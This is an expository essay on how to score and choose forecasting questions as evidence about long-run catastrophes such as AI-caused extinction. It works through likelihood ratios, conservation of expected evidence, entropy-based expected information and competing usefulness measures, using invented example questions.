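# Which forecasting questions are most informative: likelihood ratios, prior probability and long-run risk

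## Forecasting questions as evidence about long-run risk

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, and forecasters answer with a probability. Websites and tournaments run such questions on elections, wars, epidemics and new technology. Each question has rules, written in advance, for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Once the event happens or the date arrives, someone resolves the question by applying those rules, and the organisers can then score everyone who answered. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, so if the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

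A forecasting question can serve as evidence only if people can agree on its answer afterwards. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI language models think up forecasting questions, compares some candidate questions about a possible recession in the United States. Whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing within six months is a usable question because it names a concrete event. Two careful people could look at the same year and disagree about whether the economy showed signs of weakness, so a question about that would not be usable.

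### Why a question about 2100 needs nearer questions

A forecasting question can have clear resolution rules and still take decades to resolve. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked forecasters whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 people. That definition is precise enough to resolve the question. But a forecaster who answers No today can't be scored until 2100, and if the answer turns out to be Yes, almost no one will be left to score her. In the meantime, she can't learn from her mistakes on this question, and nobody else can use it to judge whether to trust her. Governments would have to act well before 2100 to prevent extinction, so the resolution would come too late to help them.

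Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly have a debatable bearing on long-run risk, while those that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. They propose asking skilled forecasters to predict each other's long-run forecasts, which can be scored within days, but concede that agreement may only reflect a shared misconception. They also suggest looking for events that resolve soon and have some connection with the long-run outcome, and using those as early warnings.

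McCaslin and colleagues give an example from climate change. Suppose we want to forecast whether more than two billion people will die or lose their homes because of climate change by 2100. Knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help, though it wouldn't settle the question. The question about the long-run outcome is the *ultimate question*, or U. The question about the nearer event is an *indicator question*, abbreviated C because forecasting researchers often call it a crux.

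An indicator has to provide evidence about the outcome, but it does not have to cause it. One of the questions in the same study resolves Yes if Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says he is at least 90% confident that an AI meeting his definition of an advanced, strategically aware planner exists. His statement would have very little effect on the world, but it would still be evidence about what sort of world it is.

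### Bayes' rule in odds form

A forecaster's *prior*, P(U), is the probability she gives the ultimate question before she learns the answer to C. Her *posterior* is her probability afterwards, which is P(U|C) if C resolves Yes and P(U|not C) if it resolves No. She can state both posteriors in advance as conditional forecasts.

The rule connecting prior and posterior is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, so 10% is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives these two expressions after a Yes:

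P(U|C) = P(C|U) × P(U) / P(C)

P(not U|C) = P(C|not U) × P(not U) / P(C)

Dividing the first by the second makes P(C) cancel, and leaves

odds of U after a Yes = odds of U before × P(C|U) / P(C|not U)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio* of a Yes. It is the probability of a Yes if the long-run outcome U is going to happen, divided by the probability of a Yes if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a No has the same form, with "not C" in place of C. An answer with a ratio of 1 gives no information about U. Both ratios are 1 in an example from Karger and colleagues, which uses the Red Sox winning the World Series as an indicator of AI catastrophe. In every other case, one answer has a ratio above 1 and the other has a ratio below 1.

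A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability, and this distinction matters more at higher probabilities. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 10% to 25%, not 30%.

Few people can say off the cuff how probable some event of 2030 is "given that catastrophe will strike by 2100". Forecasters usually find it easier to supply P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and those three numbers are enough. First find the other posterior:

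P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The next step is to convert all three probabilities of U into odds. Dividing the odds after a Yes or a No by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of that answer.

Here is a full case, with invented numbers. A forecaster puts a catastrophe before 2100 at 10%. She thinks an indicator event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that if it happens her 10% should become 25%. Then:

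- P(U|not C) = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.80 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.
- The prior odds are 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. The odds after a Yes are 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and the odds after a No are 0.0625/0.9375 = 1/15.
- The likelihood ratio of a Yes is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3. The likelihood ratio of a No is (1/15)/(1/9) = 0.6.

Counting gives the same result. In a set of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain the catastrophe and 900 do not. The indicator event happens in 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 (a quarter) end in catastrophe. The question therefore resolves Yes in 50 of the 100 catastrophic futures (50%) and in 150 of the 900 others (16.7%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

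The likelihood ratio of a Yes can be calculated from P(U) and P(U|C) alone, but the ratio of a No also requires P(C), which is easy to forget. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts in interviews for P(U) and P(U|C), and later noted that they should have asked for P(C) as well.

### The average posterior equals the prior

A forecaster cannot choose her two posteriors freely. Weight each by the chance that it will be the one she ends up with, and the average has to come back to her prior. The proof takes two lines:

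P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C) = P(U and C) + P(U and not C)

= P(U)

The second line holds because U must happen either together with C or without it. Rearranged, the rule is about the sizes of the two moves:

P(C) × (rise in P(U) after a Yes) = P(not C) × (fall in P(U) after a No)

Whether a Yes would raise or lower P(U), the possible rise and fall must be equal when each is weighted by its probability. A large, improbable move in one direction is therefore balanced by a small, probable move in the other. For example, if an event with a 1% chance would raise the risk from 10% to 90%, the rise is 80 percentage points, or 0.8 points after weighting. The weighted fall must also be 0.8 points, and a No has a 99% chance, so a No lowers the risk by about 0.81 points, to 9.2%.

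The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, whose title has become a common name for the rule, illustrates a breach of it with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused women, noticed that if a woman ran away, her flight was taken as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, the devil was said to have detained her. Fleeing and staying cannot both be evidence of guilt. A forecaster makes the same mistake by expecting to be much more worried about a risk in five years, whatever happens, but leaving their current estimate unchanged.

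The rule also limits how probable dramatic evidence can be. P(C) × P(U|C) can never exceed P(U), so if a forecaster puts P(U) at 10%, an event that would raise her estimate to 90% can have a probability of at most 11.1%. People who think a risk is tiny must therefore also think they will almost certainly never see strong evidence for it. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a forecaster who puts the risk at one in a million. He must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

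Forecasters frequently break the rule, often without noticing, because they produce the numbers separately. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes someone who first estimates P(U) at 10%, then thinks through a related event and gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%. A 20% chance of the event, with P(U) at 33% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't, would produce that figure. She advises treating the mismatch as information, since thinking about the event has changed what the person believes about U. That seems right, but the forecaster still has to settle on one consistent set of numbers before anyone calculates a likelihood ratio.

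Probabilities average out in this way, but odds generally do not, as Good (1950) warned when he set the rule as an exercise in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. With the 1% event above, the prior odds are 0.11 and the average of the two possible posterior odds is 0.19. Good credits Alan Turing with a related result for likelihood ratios: if a hypothesis is false, the expected ratio in its favour is exactly 1. A pair of ratios that fails this test therefore contains an arithmetical error. In the worked case, if U is false, a Yes has a probability of 1/6 and a ratio of 3, while a No has a probability of 5/6 and a ratio of 0.6, so each contributes 0.5 to the expected ratio.

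### Four example questions

Karger and colleagues illustrate the choice facing a question writer with two events in East Asia. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the prospect of nuclear extinction dramatically, but they put its probability below 0.00001. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that cost a few lives would barely change the long-run risk, and they put those somewhere between 1% and 10%. Good questions, they write, need likelihood ratios away from 1 and prior probabilities above zero. ("Prior" there means the probability of the indicator event, P(C), and not P(U).)

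Four invented questions illustrate the trade-off. The prior P(U) is 10% in every row, so differences between rows come only from the questions.

| Question | P(C) | P(U) after Yes | P(U) after No | Likelihood ratio of Yes | Likelihood ratio of No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare decisive | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 81 | 0.91 |
| Common weak | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Middling | 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 3 | 0.6 |
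| Required step | 54.8% | 17.9% | 0.44% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The rare decisive question is about an event like the attack on Tokyo, but much more probable. The common weak question is about an event that has about a 50% chance of happening and is only slightly connected to the risk. The middling question is the case worked through above.

The required step is an event that nearly every route to the catastrophe passes through, but which often happens without any catastrophe following. Its row starts from likelihoods: the event happens in 98% of the futures that contain the catastrophe and in 50% of those that don't. Hence P(C) = 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 54.8%, and P(U|C) = 0.098/0.548 = 17.9%. (Anyone who recomputes the last posterior from the rounded 17.9% will get 0.42% instead of 0.44%.)

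A ratio of 81 is much larger than the others, but the decisive event happens in only 9% of the futures that end in catastrophe. In the other 91%, the question resolves No and the forecaster becomes slightly less worried, although she has made no mistake and the catastrophe is still coming. Good gives a similar example of a loaded die that shows a six one time in three. An observer who doesn't know whether the die is fair has a 2/3 chance of not seeing a six on a single throw, and so of becoming more confident that it is fair.

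For the required step, by contrast, a No is more informative than a Yes. A Yes less than doubles the odds of catastrophe, while a No divides them by 25. This question would rank third of the four if we judged them only by how alarming a Yes would be.

### Where the method comes from

Likelihood ratios are much older than forecasting tournaments. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces their use as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. It also notes that the philosopher C. S. Peirce was using the phrase "weight of evidence" for the idea in 1878.

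Good's 1950 book sets out the odds form much as it appears above. Good reports that Turing suggested calling the ratio the "factor" in a conversation in 1940, and that he also suggested measuring it in decibels, as engineers measure sound. The value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their decibel values.

In Good's example, a hat holds ten fair dice and one loaded die of the kind just described. Someone draws a die, throws it nine times and gets eight sixes. The hypothesis that the die is loaded starts at −10 decibels (odds of 1 to 10), gains about 3 for each six, loses about 1 for the other throw, and finishes at 13, which is odds of 20 to 1. The decibels can be added only because the throws are independent of each other whichever die was drawn. Indicator questions about the same risk will often not be independent in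 this way. On this scale, a Yes to the rare decisive question adds 19 decibels and a No subtracts 0.4.

Deciding which question to ask is a different problem from weighing an answer that has already arrived. Good took a step towards solving it by calculating the *expected* weight of evidence from an experiment that nobody has run yet. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) went further, using Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment, given what they already believed. He then used this measure to design experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

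McCaslin and colleagues observe that most earlier forecasting research went into finding accurate forecasters and making forecasts more accurate, and comparatively little into choosing what to forecast. An early exception is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), in which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked a panel of experts which questions AI forecasting researchers should take up first. The experts also rated the suggestions for importance and feasibility, so the resulting ranking was based on opinion.

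Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make question writing a separate competition, with a numerical score for each set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues then scored questions drawn from expert interviews by their expected information, which is how much learning the answer would reduce uncertainty about U on average. Dai and colleagues now apply the same idea to questions written by AI models. They also repeat a complaint from earlier forecasting research that scores based only on likelihood ratios ignore the probability that the indicator event will happen. For example, the rare decisive question would still have a ratio of 81 if P(C) were one in a million.

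## How to score a question before it resolves

Before a question resolves, nobody knows which of its two likelihood ratios will apply, so its score has to cover both answers and weight each by its probability. Expected information does this, but calculating it requires a way to measure uncertainty.

### Entropy and expected information

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon's *entropy*, which starts from how surprising each outcome would be. If a forecaster gives an outcome a probability of p, its surprise is log2(1/p) bits. An outcome at 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, an outcome at 10% has 3.32 bits, and an outcome at 90% has 0.15 bits. Entropy is the average surprise she should expect. For a Yes/No question it is

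H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

with 0 × log2(1/0) counting as zero. Entropy is zero at 0% and 100%, where there is nothing left to learn, and it peaks at 1 bit at 50%. At 10% it is 0.469 bits, and at 90% it is also 0.469 bits, because a forecaster who is fairly sure of a Yes is just as uncertain as one who is fairly sure of a No.

*Expected information* is the entropy of U now, minus its average entropy after the answer to C:

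expected information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

McCaslin et al. and Dai et al. both call this quantity "value of information" (VOI). Economists more often use that term for the gain from making a better decision, which is usually a different number.

No question can be worth more than learning U itself, which would remove all H(P(U)) bits of uncertainty. The *percentage of maximum* is a question's expected information divided by H(P(U)).

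For the middling question, with P(U) at 10% and P(C) at 20%, the calculation takes five steps:

1. The entropy now is H(10%) = 0.469 bits.
2. After a Yes it would be H(25%) = 0.811 bits, and after a No it would be H(6.25%) = 0.337 bits.
3. The average is 0.20 × 0.811 + 0.80 × 0.337 = 0.432 bits.
4. The expected information is 0.469 − 0.432 = 0.037 bits.
5. The percentage of maximum is 0.037/0.469 = 7.9%.

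Here are all four questions, with scores calculated from unrounded figures:

| Question | Entropy after Yes | Entropy after No | Expected information | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare decisive | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.026 bits | 5.5% |
| Common weak | 0.500 | 0.436 | 0.0008 bits | 0.17% |
| Middling | 0.811 | 0.337 | 0.037 bits | 7.9% |
| Required step | 0.678 | 0.041 | 0.079 bits | 16.9% |

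The required step scores highest by a wide margin, because a No would leave the forecaster almost certain. The common weak question scores about 1/46 as high as the middling one. All four percentages are low, as are the scores of real questions about distant outcomes. When McCaslin and colleagues surveyed eight highly skilled generalist forecasters about extinction from AI, the best question averaged 6.3% of the maximum.

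### Three other routes to the same number

Expected information has several names because people arrived at it while working on different problems. Understanding why their approaches lead to the same quantity makes the number easier to interpret.

One route compares the forecaster's beliefs with what they would be if U and C had nothing to do with each other. In the 1,000 possible futures behind the middling question, 50 contain both the indicator event and the catastrophe. If the two were independent, there would be only 20 such futures (20% of 100). The other three combinations are the catastrophe without the event (50 futures, against 80 under independence), the event without the catastrophe (150 against 180), and neither (750 against 720). For each combination, take its share of all futures and multiply by the logarithm of the actual count over the independent one:

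0.05 × log2(50/20) + 0.05 × log2(50/80) + 0.15 × log2(150/180) + 0.75 × log2(750/720) = 0.037 bits

This is the *mutual information* between U and C. It is symmetric, so learning U would reduce uncertainty about C by the same 0.037 bits.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a single answer moves a forecaster. If her prior is P and her posterior is P', the divergence is

P' × log2(P'/P) + (1 − P') × log2((1 − P')/(1 − P))

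For the middling question, the divergence is 0.133 bits for a Yes and 0.013 bits for a No. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.20 × 0.133 + 0.80 × 0.013 = 0.037 bits again.

Divergence is also the gain a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score when she updates her forecast. This score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so it is zero or negative, and higher is better. Suppose she moves from 10% to 25% after the indicator resolves Yes. By her new beliefs, there is a 25% chance that the move will raise her score by log2(0.25/0.10) = 1.32 bits, and a 75% chance that it will lower her score by log2(0.90/0.75) = 0.26 bits. Her expected gain is 0.133 bits, which is the divergence. Averaged over both possible answers to the indicator, the expected gain is the expected information. McCaslin and colleagues explain their measure this way, as how much a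 forecaster can expect to gain on the ultimate question by knowing the answer to the indicator.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on eliciting experts' beliefs, includes short code for scoring questions by mutual information. The code labels its output as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so its results are too small by a factor of 3.32. It would score the middling question at 0.011. The percentage of maximum is the same in any base, provided that both numbers use the same one.

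The routes agree only if the forecaster's numbers are consistent, which the essay's formula, by design, does not require. In Molly's example, a forecaster's stated prior is 10%, but their conditional forecasts imply 13%. With the 10% prior, the average divergence is 0.059 bits, while the entropy formula gives −0.036 bits. If the forecaster revises the prior to 13%, both give 0.053 bits. A negative score always means that the inputs are inconsistent or the arithmetic is wrong, because true expected information can't be negative.

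### One answer can raise uncertainty

Divergence and entropy reduction have the same average, but for a particular answer they can differ in size and even in sign. In an example from Dai and colleagues, someone is 90% confident that a candidate will win an election, then lowers this to 50% after a scandal breaks. They have learned something, and the divergence is 0.737 bits. But they are also less sure of the outcome, so their entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, which is an entropy reduction of −0.531 bits.

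The exact relation between the two, which Dai and colleagues also give, is

entropy reduction = divergence + log2[P/(1 − P)] × (P' − P)

The extra term is proportional to the change in probability. That change averages to zero over the two answers because the average posterior equals the prior, so the extra term also averages to zero.

A technical note in the report by McCaslin and colleagues omits the extra term. It states that the divergence after a Yes is equivalent to the reduction in entropy, which is true only in special cases, such as a prior of exactly 50%. Their published scores are unaffected because they average over both answers, but a reader who applied the note to one resolved question could badly misjudge it. For example, a Yes to the middling question has a divergence of 0.133 bits and an entropy reduction of −0.342 bits. Scoring by entropy would count most alarming news about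 any risk that starts at a low probability as negative information.

The two accounts can differ widely, as they do for the rare decisive question. A Yes moves P(U) from 10% to 90%, which have the same entropy, so all of the question's 0.026 bits come from the No under the entropy account, while 98% of them come from the Yes under the divergence account. Both accounts correctly divide the same total, but the divergence account is closer to what people usually mean when they ask which answer would be informative.

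### Why other measures rank the questions differently

The next table compares expected information with three other measures that a question writer might use. The expected absolute change is the average size of the move in P(U), in percentage points, ignoring direction. The expected squared change is the average of the squared moves, and it equals the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score on U from learning the answer.

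| Question | Likelihood ratio of Yes | Expected absolute change | Expected squared change | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare decisive | 81 | 1.6 points | 0.0065 | 0.026 bits |
| Common weak | 1.11 | 1 point | 0.0001 | 0.0008 bits |
| Middling | 3 | 6 points | 0.0056 | 0.037 bits |
| Required step | 1.96 | 8.6 points | 0.0075 | 0.079 bits |

The rare decisive question ranks first by likelihood ratio and the required step third, but expected information reverses their positions. Expected absolute change ranks the four questions in the same order as expected information, but it puts the rare decisive question much closer to the common weak one. The rare decisive question scores 1.6 times as high as the common weak one in points of expected absolute change, compared with 32 times as high in bits of expected information. Expected squared change moves the rare decisive question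 up to second place, ahead of the middling one.

The likelihood ratio of a Yes ignores both P(C) and the likelihood ratio of a No, so an obvious repair is to average the two ratios. Psychologists who study how people choose questions have used this average, which they call *Bayesian diagnosticity*. They first invert any ratio below 1 so that evidence in either direction counts. The average works acceptably on our four questions, giving 12.4 for the required step, 1.93 for the middling question, 1.90 for the rare decisive one and 1.12 for the common weak one.

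Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared this measure with several rivals and found that it fails when an answer could rule out a hypothesis completely. His examples concern an imaginary planet, Vuma, where 70% of the creatures are gloms and the rest are fizos. One question is whether a creature wears a hula hoop, which almost no gloms do and almost all fizos do. Another is whether it drinks iced tea, which one glom in 10,000 does and no fizo ever does. The hula hoop question identifies the creature with 99.99% accuracy, while the tea question is nearly worthless, with an expected information of 0.00004 bits. But the creature has a 7 in 100,000 chance of drinking tea, which would prove it to be a glom. The likelihood ratio of that answer is therefore infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

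The same thing happens with the required step if the event happens in 100% of the catastrophic futures instead of 98%. A No would then rule out the catastrophe, and the average ratio would jump from 12.4 to infinity. The expected information would rise only from 0.079 to 0.093 bits, which is much more sensible for such a small change. Forecasters sometimes call an event "impossible" or "certain" when they mean very unlikely or very likely, so a question writer who used average ratios would have this problem in practice.

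Nelson also asked 151 students to rank questions about Vuma from most to least useful. He chose cases where the measures gave different rankings. The most common ranking, given by 32% of the students, exactly matched expected information. Another 27% matched expected absolute change, and nobody matched diagnosticity. The task was much easier than forecasting, because the students were given all the probabilities and the two hypotheses were equally likely. Still, the result is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that expected information fits some people's sense of a useful question.

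Expected absolute change doesn't have the problem with infinities. It equals 2 × P(U) × P(not U) × the difference between P(C|U) and P(C|not U), so for a fixed prior it ranks questions by that difference alone, which can be a useful shortcut. But it gives no extra weight to answers that bring near-certainty, and in another of Nelson's cases it ranks two questions in the opposite order from expected information. All gloms and 62% of fizos wear hula hoops, while 28% of gloms and 78% of fizos drink tea. The tea question moves beliefs more on average (21 points against 16), but the hula hoop question has more expected information (0.22 bits against 0.16) because a creature without a hula hoop must be a fizo.

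In Nelson's simulations with random probabilities, at least two measures of usefulness disagreed about which of two questions was better in 7% of trials. With fifteen questions, there was some disagreement in more than 99% of trials. The choice of measure will therefore probably change the order somewhere in a long list of candidate questions.

### What decides which measure is right

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a test for choosing between these measures. They call a measure valid if it equals the value of news to somebody facing some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it is zero for news that changes no beliefs, is never negative, and gives two pieces of news the same expected total whichever arrives first.

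Entropy reduction for a single answer fails the second test, as the election example showed. Absolute change passes the first two tests but fails the third. Suppose the forecaster will eventually learn both U and the answer to the middling question, C. If she learns U first, P(U) moves by 18 points on average, and the answer to C then adds nothing. If she learns C first, P(U) moves by 6 points on average, then by another 16.9 when she learns U, for a total of 22.9. She learns the same things in both cases, but the second total is larger because P(U) sometimes moves one way and then back. In bits, the total is 0.469 either way.

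Divergence and squared change both pass all three tests, but they can rank questions differently. Frankel and Kamenica trace the difference to the decisions underlying each measure. The simplest decision is a choice between two actions in which the better action changes when P(U) crosses a threshold r. News that moves P(U) from q to p is worth the distance from r to p if r lies between q and p, and nothing otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, moving from 49% to 90% is worth 0.4, while moving from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, because the person would already have chosen the same action.

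Every valid measure for a Yes/No outcome is a weighted total of these threshold decisions. Squared change gives the same weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. Divergence gives a threshold r the weight 1/[r(1 − r)], which is 4 at 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. This explains the order of our four questions. A Yes to the rare decisive question moves P(U) past many thresholds, but most of them are in the middle of the range, where divergence gives them little weight. A No to the required step moves P(U) from 10% to 0.44%, past thresholds that divergence weights far more heavily.

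The better weighting depends on the probabilities at which people change their decisions. For catastrophic risks, the extra weight on low thresholds seems about right, because governments and companies take precautions against disasters at probabilities of 1% or much less, and few would wait for 50%. But that is a judgement about how people ought to act, and someone who disagrees could reasonably prefer squared change. Someone who faces a single decision needs neither weighting. If the threshold for that decision is 50%, for instance, the rare decisive question is the only one of the four with any value, since no answer to the others would raise P(U) from 10% to above 50%.

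The choice matters much less when the belief changes only slightly. Dai and colleagues show that the divergence is then approximately the squared change divided by 2 × ln 2 × P(1 − P), so an answer that moves a belief twice as far carries about four times as many bits. This approximation gives 0.0008 bits for the common weak question, which matches the exact value to four decimal places, but it gives 0.052 bits for the rare decisive question, which is twice the exact value.

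### Forecasters who start from very different priors

Expected information depends heavily on P(U), which is a problem when people with different priors score the same question. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the generalist forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the AI risk experts put it at 16.8%. The entropy of U is 0.025 bits at 0.25% and 0.653 bits at 16.8%. For a forecaster at 0.25%, even a question that fully revealed U would score slightly less than the rare decisive question does for someone at 10%. If we averaged raw bits over a mixed group, the most worried people would determine almost the whole result.

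The percentage of maximum corrects for this. McCaslin and colleagues chose it as their main result because it is easier to interpret and doesn't penalise forecasters with a low P(U). They calculate each person's percentage before averaging, so a sceptic who would learn a tenth of their own maximum counts as much as a worried expert who would learn a tenth of theirs.

The correction makes the best possible score 100% for everybody, but the same evidence can still score differently under different priors. Suppose three forecasters agree that the middling event happens in 50% of catastrophic futures and 16.7% of the others, and differ only in their priors. The question scores 7.9% of the maximum at a prior of 10%, 4.2% at 0.25% and 2.0% at one in a million. As the prior shrinks, the expected information from this evidence shrinks faster than the entropy of U. A sceptic's lower percentage therefore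 doesn't necessarily mean that she finds the evidence less diagnostic.

It also hides how much uncertainty a question removes in absolute terms. A question that scores 7.9% of the maximum removes 0.037 bits for a forecaster who starts at 10%, but about 0.0000017 bits for a forecaster who starts at one in a million. If the second forecaster is right, the question was hardly worth asking. Averaging can also conceal how far forecasters disagree about a question. McCaslin and colleagues report that many of the best-ranked questions ranked highly because of one strongly positive opinion, and that for every question at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer. They defend the plain average by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. This is fair, but a reader still needs to see the individual scores.

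*Relative risk*, P(U|C)/P(U), is even harder to compare between people, because it cannot exceed 1/P(U). Someone who puts P(U) at 16.8% can have a relative risk of at most 6, while someone who puts it at 0.25% can have one as high as 400. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for both groups in the survey was about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, travel or the internet. Its average relative risk was 13.4 for the generalists and 1.9 for the experts. Relative risk also doesn't reliably rank questions within a group. The generalists' average was 3.2 for a warning sign of deceptive AI and 2.5 for a question about revenue from deep learning, but the revenue question ranked second by expected information and the warning sign fourth.

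### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Expected information is the best default for ranking candidate questions when nobody has named a particular decision. It accounts for both answers and their probabilities, stays finite when an answer would be conclusive, and gives the same expected total whatever order the answers arrive in. The main argument against it is that it gives heavy weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. This makes the ranking sensitive to whether a forecaster writes 0.4% or 0.04%, and few people can tell those apart by introspection. A question writer who distrusts such small numbers can check the ranking against expected squared change, and should do so anyway if a tournament will use the Brier score.

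When several forecasters have scored the questions, the percentage of maximum is the better number to average, with raw bits and priors reported beside it. The expected absolute change is easy to explain to readers who don't think in bits ("the answer will probably change your estimate by about 6 points"), but it shouldn't be added up across questions.

The likelihood ratio is most useful after the question has resolved. It is the only one of these measures that does not depend on the prior, so people with priors of 1% and 30% can both apply it to their own odds, as long as they accept the two likelihoods behind it. Expected information can't be used this way because its average includes an answer that didn't happen. Divergence is the right measure for comparing how far different answers moved a forecaster.

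If someone has a particular decision to make, none of these scores can replace decision value. A question has zero decision value when no answer would change what that person does, even if the question is worth many bits.

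## Rare decisive events and common weak ones

A question about an event that would raise the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, scores below the middling question, whose Yes would raise the risk only to 25%. A question writer needs to know how to weigh the strength of a Yes against its probability.

### The price of rarity

When C is very unlikely, a No hardly moves the forecaster. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the fall in P(U) after a No becomes about ten times smaller, and its divergence, which varies with the square of the move, about a hundred times smaller. That leaves nearly all the value in the Yes:

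expected information ≈ P(C) × divergence of a Yes

For the rare decisive question, a Yes has a divergence of 2.54 bits, and 1% of that is 0.0254 bits. The exact score is 0.0259 bits.

By this rule, an event half as likely needs a Yes with twice the divergence to be worth the same. P(C) can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the divergence of an alarming Yes cannot exceed log2(1/P(U)), which is 3.32 bits when P(U) is 10% and is reached only if a Yes makes the catastrophe certain. Raising the probability of catastrophe after a Yes from 90% to 100% adds only 31% to the divergence. A question writer who adds conditions to make an event more dramatic will therefore usually reduce its probability by a larger factor than she increases the divergence.

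The next table gives the break-even probabilities when P(U) is 10%. Each row is a possible event, and the last two columns show how probable it must be for a question about it to be as informative as the common weak question (0.0008 bits) or the middling one (0.037 bits).

| P(U) after a Yes | Divergence of the Yes | P(C) needed to match common weak | P(C) needed to match middling |
|---|---|---|---|
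| 25% | 0.13 bits | 0.60% (1 in 167) | 20% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 0.11% (1 in 920) | 4.6% |
| 90% | 2.54 bits | 0.03% (1 in 3,200) | 1.4% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 0.02% (1 in 4,100) | 1.1% |

A question about an event that would raise P(U) to 90% is more informative than the common weak question if the event's probability is above about 1 in 3,200. The event would need a probability of about 1.4% for the question to be as informative as the middling question, and about 2.9% to match the required step.

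So "ask about dramatic events" and "ask about likely events" are both bad general rules. Someone who always asked about the more dramatic event would choose a 90% event with a 0.1% chance of happening over the middling question, which is about fifteen times as informative. Someone who always asked about the likelier event would choose the common weak question over the rare decisive one and get 1/32 of the information.

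The middling question scores higher than the rare decisive one mainly because of what a No contributes. A Yes adds about the same to both scores (0.027 bits for the middling question and 0.025 for the rare decisive one), because the middling event is twenty times as likely but its Yes has about a nineteenth of the divergence. A No adds another 0.010 bits for the middling question, but only 0.0005 for the rare decisive one.

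### Limits on what a rare event can show

Since P(C) × P(U|C) cannot exceed P(U), the probability of an event limits how alarming it can be:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

An event with a 50% chance can at most double the risk, one with a 20% chance can multiply it by at most five, and one with a 1% chance by at most a hundred. A question writer therefore faces a trade-off, because she can't find an event that is both likely and very alarming unless she already thinks the catastrophe is likely.

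A similar limit applies to everything a forecaster will ever learn, from any number of questions. The chance that her estimate ever reaches x is at most P(U)/x. Suppose she stops updating when her estimate first reaches x. Her final estimate must still average P(U) across all possible futures. If she reaches x in a share s of those futures, they alone contribute at least s × x to the average, so s × x cannot be more than P(U). For example, a forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. The same rule gives the one-in-a-thousand limit for McCaslin and colleagues' imaginary sceptic.

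This matters to anyone who plans to wait for strong evidence before acting. If a government will act only once forecasters give an event a 50% chance, and they now give it 0.1%, they must think the government has at most a 0.2% chance of ever acting.

Because expected information is symmetric, a question can never give more information about U than its own entropy. For a 1% event that limit is 0.081 bits, which the question reaches only if the event and the catastrophe always occur together. With P(U) at 10%, a question about a 1% event gives the most information if the event makes the catastrophe certain, and it then gives 0.034 bits, slightly less than the middling question.

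Forecasters can use the entropy limit to discard candidate questions before making conditional forecasts. The question about an attack on Tokyo, which has a probability below 0.00001, can't provide more than 0.00018 bits, whatever the ultimate question is. The common weak question provides more than four times that much information about a 10% risk.

### Rare compared with what?

A question about an event with a probability of only 0.5% can be useful if that probability is high compared with the risk itself. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, one generalist forecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%. The forecaster put the chance of AI systems shutting many people out of bank accounts or elections at 0.5%, and said that this event would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, to 10%. For this forecaster, the question scored 25% of the maximum, several times the 5.5%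 scored by the rare decisive question.

The reason is that this forecaster expects the event in half of the futures that end in extinction. That share is P(C|U), and it follows from the numbers already given:

P(C|U) = P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U) = 0.005 × 0.10 / 0.001 = 50%

The share is only 9% for the rare decisive question. An improbable event can be a good indicator of an even less probable catastrophe if the catastrophe rarely happens without it.

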